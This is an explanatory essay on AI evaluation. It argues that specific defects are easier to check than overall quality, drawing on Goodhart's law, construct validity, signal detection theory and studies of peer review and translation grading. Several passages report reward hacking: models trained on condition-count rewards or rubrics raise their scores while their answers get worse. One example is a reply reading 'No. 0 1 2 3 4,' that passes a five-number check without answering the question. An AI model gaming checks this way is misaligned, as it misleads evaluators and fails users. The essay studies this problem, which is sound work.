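# Why defects are easier to measure than overall quality in AI evaluation

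## What an AI evaluation measures and what it leaves out

An AI evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence system performs. Developers use evaluations to track progress and decide which version of a system to release, and buyers use them to compare products. Most evaluations look for specific faults, such as a program that fails a test, an answer that differs from the reference, or a summary that exceeds its word limit. These *defects* are often easier to establish than *overall quality*, meaning how well a piece of work serves its purpose, all things considered. *Asymmetric detectability* describes this difference but is not an established term. The difference matters more because developers also train systems on evaluation scores and use the scores to choose between systems, so qualities that nobody scored may suffer.

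In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and got a substantive explanation. Three other language models, acting as judges, gave it an average score of 9.33 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then asked the same question but required the answer to include exactly five numbers. The entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". A small program counted five numbers and gave the reply full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00.

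The checklist had one item, and the reply passed it. The program counted correctly, but it could not measure whether the reply answered the question. One can dispute the 2.00, since it came from language models, which have their own biases, but hardly anyone who asked the question would want the second reply.

### Benchmarks, graders and rubrics

The five-number condition comes from IFBench, a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers share to compare systems. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built it from 300 prompts and 58 kinds of condition, including a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They wrote a short Python function to check each kind. A *grader* is the person, ordinary program (like these functions) or language model that applies the scoring rule.

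Programs can grade a task well when it has a definite result. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the function is given 15 and 20 and does not return 5, it is wrong. There is no such test for a good essay, because nobody has a definition of "good" that a program could apply. Evaluators then use people, who are slow and expensive, or language models, which are faster and cheaper but can score the same answer differently on two runs.

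A *rubric*, a list of separate criteria, each with a weight, makes it possible to check such work item by item. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational assessment, where graders score one criterion at a time with an analytic rubric and give a single overall judgement with a holistic one. For AI evaluation, they use "rubric" in the analytic sense. A *holistic judgement* is one verdict on the whole piece of work, made without a list of criteria.

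Some criteria are *presence-based*, meaning an answer meets them by containing something, such as a warning about side effects. Others are *absence-based*, meaning an answer meets them by avoiding something, such as a false statement. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a language-model grader must assess each criterion independently and return only true or false for each. It is not asked to judge whether the answer is good overall. Criteria that describe undesirable behaviour carry negative weights, and the grader returns true for them when it finds that behaviour.

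A rubric's score also depends on how its criteria are weighted. If a rubric for medical advice had twenty equally weighted criteria, one of them the correct dose, an answer that got only the dose wrong would still score 95%. Aich and colleagues examined 48 rubrics written by human experts, from the benchmarks GDPval and Terminal-Bench, and found that 10 had the weights backwards, with less essential requirements carrying more of the score. They used panels of five expert personas played by a language model to judge what was essential, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

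### One score as description and as reward

All these scores are *proxies*, quantities that stand in for what someone wants to know. Developers can use a proxy to describe a finished system, as in a published table of results, or to change the system. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is then the *reward*. Selection has a similar effect without adjusting the model. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best score has also pushed towards whatever the score covers.

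IFBench-style checks are easy to turn into a reward. In Yoon and colleagues' version, the reward is the fraction of a prompt's conditions that the answer meets. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a similar reward. Its score on IFEval, an older benchmark of the same type, rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Results on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. When a request conflicted with its condition, as in a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models with this training tended to prioritize the condition, whereas many other models would prioritize the recipe.

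Yoon and colleagues ran the training on five model set-ups and measured quality directly. On average, the score for meeting conditions rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model had already passed the check before training, so the overall decline cannot have come only from newly passed prompts where any answer that meets the condition has to be bad.

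These results support a different claim from the DeepSeek reply, which shows that a measure missed something. Showing that pursuing the measure made the missed thing worse requires a comparison before and after training. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system's score goes up while the system moves away from what the score was meant to represent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it in models trained on rubrics, which won on the rubric but lost on holistic judgement.

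### Construct validity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its designers and users think it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that can't be measured directly. Such a trait is called a *construct*, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the reference answer, and the claim is whatever the authors conclude about reasoning. If any of these parts is poorly connected to the next, a high score is poor evidence for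 the claim.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two checks. Results from tests of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track results from tests of other constructs less closely (discriminant validity). IFBench has poor convergent validity if one takes it as a measure of following instructions in general, which is how the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis uses it. An instruction contains a request as well as conditions, and Yoon and colleagues found that the leading models that met more of the conditions tended to answer the request less well. Validity depends on the claim someone makes with a score, and IFBench is a much better measure of "precise instruction following", the narrower target that Pyatkin and colleagues named.

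### Goodhart's law

A valid measure can also become invalid. The best-known statement of this comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

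The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of the paper's examples is the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students as it becomes the result everyone expects.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that later writers have interpreted the law so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous, and that Campbell's law, a similar observation about social statistics, arguably came first. An important ambiguity for AI is whether the law describes a decline in the measure or in the thing measured. Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences are both about the measure becoming uninformative, and neither implies that the thing measured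 gets worse. If every school drills its pupils for an exam, the marks may become a poor guide to learning even if pupils learn as much as before.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI evaluation, the argument runs as follows.

1. Graders detect specific defects more reliably than they judge overall quality.
2. Evaluations therefore cover mainly what people can specify and check.
3. Training and selection push systems towards what the evaluations cover.
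4. Covered and uncovered qualities compete, at least sometimes.

*Unmeasured qualities*, those that matter to the user but do not affect the score, can get worse while scores rise. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen, but it is harder to determine how often it happens and how much worse those qualities get.

The first premise is that graders judge particular faults more reliably than overall merit. Huyen's example of a book summary makes this plausible, since anyone can spot gibberish, but judging a coherent summary may require reading the book. The example also exposes a weakness in the premise, because a coherent summary may contain a false claim that takes just as much reading to find. In some activities, the order reverses. Huyen points out that in chess, the result of a game is easier to evaluate than the strength of a single move.

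Survey evidence supports the second premise, which would be false if most evaluations scored whole pieces of work under realistic conditions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These figures may not describe current practice, and they don't show that evaluators chose exact matching because overall quality is harder to judge. Of the same benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from older ones, so some evaluators may have adopted exact matching simply because it came with the questions.

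Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's parameters; someone has to train on the score or use it to make a choice. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the third premise in its strongest form, arguing that benchmarks become direct inputs to the reward, with nothing between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. That is too strong as a general description. A test that developers never see and customers ignore has no effect on models, and if most evaluations were like that, the premise would be false. It would also be false if training on a score didn't improve the quality the score covers, but the gains that Pyatkin and colleagues report on unfamiliar conditions rule this out for at least one kind of check.

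One objection to the fourth premise is that a more capable model may be better at everything, measured or not. If all the qualities always rose together, or the unmeasured ones stayed the same, a high score would at worst exaggerate the model's overall quality. Gasser and colleagues call trade-offs inevitable because gains in one area do not reliably predict performance in another, but this shows only that the areas are partly independent, not that gains in one cause losses in another. Formal models can specify when to expect such losses.

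Yoon and colleagues also tried a reward with a small bonus for answers that met at least one condition and were about as probable, given the question alone, as the answers the model produced before training. With this reward, the score for meeting conditions rose from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59, so the two can improve together. But the score for meeting conditions rose less than half as much as it did under the plain reward, as one would expect if part of the larger gain came at the expense of quality.

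### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Data contamination and mislabelling are two familiar benchmark problems that are easy to confuse with the one described here. *Data contamination* occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data, so that it can recall answers instead of working them out. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the programming site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. *Mislabelling* occurs when the answer key is wrong, so that the grader marks correct answers as mistakes. Both problems can make a score inaccurate even when the benchmark tests the right thing. The remedies are to write new questions or correct the answer key, neither of which changes what the benchmark is meant to test.

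The problem with the DeepSeek reply was what the benchmark scored, and neither remedy would fix that. Pyatkin and colleagues had already paired unreleased prompts with new conditions to keep the test out of training data, and the program's count was right.

Some cases are less clear-cut. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs but was recognising chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by over 20%. This is a failure of construct validity, which can occur without leaked questions or wrong labels. But a collapsed lung is a specific condition that a doctor can confirm, so choosing better images can fix the test.

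## Why one fault is easier to establish than overall merit

One wrong date is enough to show that a biography contains an error, but showing that it is accurate means checking every claim, and even an accurate biography may not be good. There are several reasons for this difference, and some of them give weaker support than they seem to for the premise that graders detect defects more reliably than they judge overall quality.

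### Counterexamples and general claims

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry between proving and refuting general statements. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but one black swan proves the statement false. Popper traced this to the logical form of general statements, which never follow from statements about single cases but can be contradicted by them.

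The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming*: people can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. In *On the reliability of programs* he calculated that trying them all, at about 16,000 per second, would take 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Any sample small enough to run might miss whole classes of critical cases.

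*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the set of inputs is finite. This is practical only when there are few inputs. A computer that did a billion multiplications per second would get through Dijkstra's set in about seven months. For 64-bit numbers it would need far longer than the age of the universe, and there are even more possible requests to a chat model. Dijkstra's solution was to examine how a program is built and reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. That requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has an exact statement of what makes an essay good.

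A failed test is also less conclusive than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the Duhem–Quine thesis, according to which scientists often cannot test a theory in isolation, because each prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments, other theories and human error. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's mechanics predicted. They kept Newton's laws, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and found Neptune in 1846. Likewise, when a program fails a test, the mistake may be in the test. Popper also conceded that people can always escape a refutation by changing a definition, as a developer does by calling a bug intended behaviour. These problems matter less in software than in physics, because a developer can usually read both the program and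 the test and see which is wrong.

The asymmetry reverses for claims that something exists. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no number of failed searches would prove that they don't. The presence-based criterion "mentions a side effect" is an existence claim, so one sentence can show that an answer meets it, whereas the absence-based criterion "makes no false statement" is a general claim, so one sentence can show that an answer fails it. But because an answer is finite, a grader who can judge every sentence in it can determine whether it meets or fails either criterion.

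The larger limitation is that Popper's logic applies to general claims, and "this essay is good" is not one. A single error refutes the claim that an essay has no errors, but an essay with an error may still be the best one submitted. Popper's logic explains why it is easier to prove that a fault exists than to prove that there are none, but proving that there are none is a different task from judging overall quality.

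### What a run of clean trials leaves open

Passed tests limit how common failures can be, but they don't prove that failures never happen. Suppose a system fails on a share p of all requests, and a tester draws n requests at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

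*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper took the rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983) and advised using it for more than 30 patients. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and at that rate a service with a million requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

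One failure is enough to show that the failure rate isn't zero. It still leaves the rate uncertain, since one failure in 300 trials is compatible with anything from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Evaluators also have to find the failure first, and a fault that affects one request in a thousand has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 trials.

The rule of three applies only when the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one trial, and an absence of failures on questions that the developer also used in training is almost no evidence about performance on new ones. The rule also leaves out whatever else the tester knows, such as how often the previous version failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the estimate, and warns that cautious upper bounds can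 backfire when people use them in further calculations.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how the pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. If 300 answers all pass five different checks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for each check, and adding the five gives 5%. But none of the 300 answers failed any check, so the upper bound on the share of answers that fail at least one is also 1%.

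### Several requirements at once

Suppose a piece of work is sound only if it meets five independent requirements, and each is met 80% of the time. Then only about 33% (0.8⁵) of such work will be sound. For 90% to be sound, each requirement must be met about 98% of the time. Dijkstra used the same formula for programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the program is correct with probability about pᴺ, so a large program needs components that are almost certainly correct.

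If a piece must meet five requirements to be sound, and has an independent 80% chance of meeting each, the probability that it is sound is 33%. A single failed check lowers that probability to zero, which is enough to establish that the piece is unsound. A single passed check raises it only to 41%, and even after four passes it is 80%, because the fifth requirement remains unchecked.

The figure of 33% assumes that failures on the five requirements are independent. If the same 20% of answers failed all five, 80% of answers would meet every requirement. If no answer failed more than one, the five separate groups of 20% would add up to 100%, and no answer would meet every requirement. Skill tends to help with several requirements at once, so the figure for real work is probably above 33%.

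The argument also assumes that every requirement is essential. In *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, Reich (2018) separates a product's *necessary* qualities from its *strategic* ones. Customers take necessary qualities for granted and tend to reject a product that lacks one. Strategic qualities, usually only a handful, set a product apart and give customers a reason to buy it. For a translation, being in the right language is necessary, while a memorable style might be strategic. The conjunction argument applies to necessary qualities. A grader who checks only those can reject unacceptable translations but can't tell which acceptable one is best.

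### Faults that sit in one place

A wrong date is confined to one sentence, so a grader with an answer key can check it without judging the rest of the essay. If two graders disagree, they can compare the same sentence with the same key. They can also divide the work, since one person may take an hour to find an error that another can confirm in seconds. A grader who finds an essay dull or badly proportioned can't point to a single sentence that shows it.

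Reich's distinction between compositional and emergent properties helps explain why one fault is easier to establish than overall merit. A property of a whole is *compositional* if one can calculate it from the same property of the parts, as the mass of a machine is the sum of the masses of its components. Otherwise it is *emergent*. Reich's example of an emergent property in software is security, since a system's security generally depends on more than the security of its components. The number of wrong dates in a biography is compositional, so a grader can count them chapter by chapter and add up the results. Whether the biography gives a convincing picture of its subject is emergent, because every chapter may be sound while the book as a whole repeats itself or leaves out the most important decade.

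This reason applies only to some defects. A contradiction between two distant passages isn't located in one place, and many false claims aren't covered by any answer key. Evaluators who want quick checks will tend to choose local faults with known answers, which can make defects in general look easier to detect than they are.

### Weighing one quality against another

In the early 1960s Dijkstra wrote a review of a newly announced computer to send to a leading computing journal. Colleagues urged him to submit it, but he did not dare. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he explained that the field had no generally accepted criteria for judging a machine. He was convinced that his own were valid but feared that the journal would reject the review as "a matter of personal taste".

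Accepted criteria would have removed only part of the difficulty, because people also have to weigh criteria against each other. Reich observes that a system usually cannot excel in every quality at once, and that low price, for example, often conflicts with long life. Suppose that two readers agree on the following scores out of 10 for two explanations of a tax rule.

| | Thoroughness | Brevity | Total if thoroughness counts for 70% | Total if thoroughness counts for 30% |
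|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Short explanation | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

An accountant might use the weights that favour the long explanation, and someone filling in a simple tax return might use the others. Neither has made a mistake, and averaging their verdicts would give their average preference, which may not suit either of them.

An evaluator can reduce this disagreement by specifying who the work is for. According to Reich, measuring quality requires a context of use, a choice of attributes, and requirements for those attributes. A narrower context makes the measure more valid there but less applicable elsewhere. Reich concludes that a notion as broad as "being successful" is hardly measurable. A score for "explains this rule to first-time filers" could be quite reliable, but the accountant would learn little from it. Evaluators also don't need to agree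 on weights to rank two pieces of work when one is better in every respect.

Adding more criteria may not help. Reich argues that products can become harder to tell apart as the number of quality dimensions grows. In a simulation of 100 random points, the largest and smallest distances in the set became more alike as the number of dimensions rose. This is weak evidence about rubrics, because the simulation used random values, while the qualities of real work tend to vary together.

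Judging how serious a defect is requires weights, just as judging overall merit does. A grader can establish that a date in an essay is wrong without any weights, but needs them to decide whether to deduct one mark or ten. Defects still have an advantage, because the grader can report the error and let the user decide how much it matters.

### Detectability as a number

*Signal detection theory* defines "easier to detect" precisely. Psychologists first used it to study how well people tell a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including lie detection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. In the theory, each item produces an impression of some strength in the observer, who answers "yes" when that strength exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*.

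For a fault check, the faulty pieces are the signals. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of faulty pieces that the grader flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of sound pieces that the grader flags. The *sensitivity index*, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average impression from faulty pieces and the average impression from sound ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

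The function z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the grader cannot tell faulty pieces from sound ones, and a higher d′ means the grader separates them better. The detectability of a property is the d′ that a particular grader reaches on a particular collection of work. Asymmetric detectability is the claim that, for the same effort, d′ tends to be higher for specific defects than for differences in overall quality.

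The hit rate alone is not enough, because a grader can raise it to 100% by flagging everything. Stanislaw and Todorov's main illustration has 93% hits and 31% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2. A stricter grader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has nearly the same d′ but a different criterion. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved, and remedies for declining sensitivity would not fix that.

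If the stricter grader is the fault check, its d′ is about 2, since z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. We can compare it with a hypothetical rater who reads whole pieces and separates good work from better work with a d′ of 0.5. Stanislaw and Todorov give a formula, Φ(d′/√2), for the chance of choosing correctly when a grader sees one piece of each kind side by side. Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a proportion. The fault check would pick out the faulty piece 92% of the time, and the rater would pick out the better piece 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

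Averaging several raters' scores can make judgments of overall merit as accurate as the fault check. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, averaging leaves the expected difference between the scores of good and better work unchanged, but the random error in each average is divided by the square root of the number of raters. Four raters together have a d′ of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and choose correctly 76% of the time. Matching the fault check takes 16 raters, since 0.5 × 4 = 2.

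This remedy fails when raters share a bias. If they all overrate long answers, their average will too, no matter how many raters there are. More generally, if the errors of any two raters have correlation r, then n raters are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/r, so with a correlation of 1/16 or more, no panel, however large, would match the fault check.

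Correlations among language models can be much higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the errors of the raters in the example were this strongly correlated, even an unlimited number of raters would reach a d′ of only 0.8. However, the nine judges were assigning labels such as "contradiction", and the correlation may be different when judges rate quality.

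The index separates sensitivity from the criterion only if the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful. Some evidence suggests that the separation roughly holds for language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

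Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials with three language models to test whether temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, affects only the criterion. Temperature also changed sensitivity (d′), so a d′ measured in one configuration of a grader may not apply to another.

The values of 2 and 0.5 are also only illustrative, and other values could easily reverse the result. For example, almost any rater can tell a superb essay from gibberish, but only a specialist may notice a subtle legal error. A fair test of whether defects are easier to detect has to compare a defect with a difference in overall quality that matters about as much to the user.

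### Three meanings of "easier to measure"

People who call defects easier to measure may mean that defects take less effort to check, that raters agree about them more, or that they are more valid signs of what matters. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Graders need little time, money or expertise to reach a given d′ on many defects, because the defects are local or can be checked against an answer key. The rule of three shows how much more work it can take to find rare ones. The tax example gives a reason to expect raters who work separately to agree less about overall quality, because people can agree on every component and still disagree on the total. But raters can also agree because they share a bias, as when all nine language models got the same 51 items wrong.

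Validity depends on how well a defect's presence or absence predicts whether the work serves its purpose. Of the reasons given here, only the conjunction argument directly concerns validity, and only for requirements that are necessary. A spelling mistake is easy to find and hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence of whether an argument is sound. A security hole may take an expert days to find and still be an excellent reason to reject a program. Counting the five numbers in DeepSeek's reply was easy and left nothing to disagree about, but the count didn't show whether the answer was useful.

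## Whether judges agree more about faults than about merit

Journals usually send a manuscript to at least two reviewers, who separately recommend whether to publish it. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993; first published 1991) compared these recommendations to find out whether experts agree more about weak work than about strong work. The largest set covered 1,319 manuscripts from the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*. When one reviewer recommended rejection, the other agreed 70% of the time, but when one recommended acceptance, the other agreed only 44% of the time. Across four journals, agreement ranged from 70% to 78% on rejection and from 44% to 66% on acceptance. Two sets of reviewers who rated the same 150 grant proposals also agreed more often on low ratings (76%) than on high ones (54%).

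### Correcting for chance

These percentages are misleading, as Demorest pointed out in a commentary published with Cicchetti's article. Reviewers for the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* recommended rejection about 65% of the time. If they had decided at random but at that rate, they would still have agreed on 65% of rejections and on only 35% of acceptances. Researchers often correct for this with *kappa* (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

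κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For rejection, κ is (0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.14. For acceptance, it is (0.44 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), which is also 0.14. The two values must match when reviewers have only two options, because every disagreement about accepting a paper is also a disagreement about rejecting it.

Cicchetti accepted the criticism but replied that κ can differ between recommendations when there are three or more options. At a medical journal with 866 submissions and six possible recommendations, κ was 0.44 for outright rejection and between 0.27 and 0.33 for the three kinds of acceptance. But at the *American Psychologist*, Demorest found nearly equal values, 0.52 for outright rejection and 0.51 for unconditional acceptance. Cicchetti also mentions an analysis of heart-research grants in which reviewers seemed to agree most about the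 proposals with the highest grades. Reviewers may agree somewhat more on rejection at some journals, but most of the gap in the raw percentages comes from how often reviewers recommend rejection.

A recommendation to reject is also an overall verdict, so these figures test the premise only indirectly. Asking reviewers about particular aspects of a paper may not help, because their answers can reflect their overall impression. In 1977 Mahoney sent 75 reviewers manuscripts with identical introductions and methods but different results. Reviewers who saw positive results usually recommended acceptance with moderate revisions; those who saw negative results usually recommended rejection or major revisions. Although the methods were identical, reviewers' ratings of them had a correlation of 0.94 with how publishable they thought the manuscript was.

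### Two committees for the same papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they had run in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. The decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process were as follows.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
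|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

Each committee rejected more than 80% of the papers the other rejected, but accepted only about half of those the other accepted. As at the journals, this difference disappears after correction for chance, with a κ of 0.33 for both rejections and acceptances.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the papers had received in the seven years since the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at picking out good ones.

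The first half of that conclusion is too strong, since 0.22 is a weak correlation and one rejected paper later collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The contrast between the two halves is also smaller than it looks, because accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation. If scores were normally distributed and predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 in the bottom three-quarters would imply one of about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that, which is some evidence that reviewers discriminate less well among strong papers. Citations are a rough measure of merit because they also reflect fashion and fame.

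NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if other reviewers had repeated the process. Agreement (κ) was about 0.35, close to the 2014 result.

Agreement was much lower at the very top. When the committees recommended the best papers for an oral or "spotlight" presentation, one chose 29 and the other 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, for a κ of about 0.08. Part of this drop would occur even if reviewers were equally accurate at every level, because a small difference in score can move a paper out of the top 3%. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If those scores were normally distributed, the lists should have shared about 7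 papers, for a κ of about 0.23. The difference of four papers could be due to chance, and the committees also considered how much a paper would interest a broad audience.

Reviewers in the 2021 experiment could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. That is a κ of about 0.11, well below the value for accepting or rejecting the whole paper. Ethical concerns are a vague kind of fault, and Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag. Reviewers might agree much better about a wrong step in a proof, but a judgement about a single fault isn't necessarily reliable. In two further cases, the committees agreed that a paper had a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal.

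### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation allows a more direct test, because graders have judged the same translations both by marking errors and by giving overall scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used a scheme called *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment and labelled each one by type and severity. A minor error usually carried a penalty of 1 point and a major error 5, while a segment too garbled to analyse carried 25.

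The texts came from the 2020 evaluation at WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. There were 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments, each in ten versions, two or three of them by people. WMT's own graders (crowd workers, researchers and translators) had given overall scores from 0 to 100. They had ranked one human translation into German first, another fourth and a third last. The professionals who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

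The professionals were also more skilled than WMT's graders, so error marking alone may not explain this result. To separate the two effects, Freitag and colleagues asked another group of professionals to give one overall score from 0 to 6. That group also put all the human translations first and ranked the machine systems in much the same order as the error counts did. Expertise therefore mattered more for ranking systems than whether graders marked errors or gave an overall score.

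*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, on individual segments in this data, graders marking errors under MQM agreed significantly more than graders giving overall scores. Agreement between pairs of MQM graders was 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English. This is the clearest support for the premise in the translation data, though it concerns agreement and not validity. Freitag and colleagues treated the MQM ratings as a "platinum standard" and judged other methods by how closely they matched it, so their correlations cannot show that MQM is more valid.

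The number of errors found also depends heavily on the grader. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), two groups used the same instructions on the same English–German translations, and one marked 0.45 errors per segment while the other marked 1.00. A new group of experienced MQM graders marked 0.53, whereas the original MQM graders had marked 3.37. System rankings can stay the same if graders miss the same share of each system's errors, but a count of 0.53 is a poor estimate of how many errors a text contains.

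WMT combined the two methods in 2024 when it introduced *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). Graders mark major and minor errors without sorting them into types, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT ranks systems by the overall score. Its 2025 ESA data cover 14 language pairs, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

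Overall scores remain noisy, but graders agree somewhat more when they see several translations side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score ten English–Japanese versions of WMT's 2025 texts, either one at a time or several side by side. When graders saw one at a time, two graders' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. With three side by side, the difference fell to 17 points, and the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds. WMT seems to have adopted something similar, since *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, lists the report on WMT's 2026 evaluation under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

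### Errors and overall scores from the same experts

The best machine translations now contain few obvious errors, and Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that WMT's graders work too fast to find the subtle ones. They gave 13 professional translators unlimited time to assess English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation, one by a person and seven by the top-rated machine systems. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and found 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's graders spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. In-house graders who followed WMT's procedure but spent 2.5 minutes found 3.34, so most of the increase didn't depend on the new procedure.

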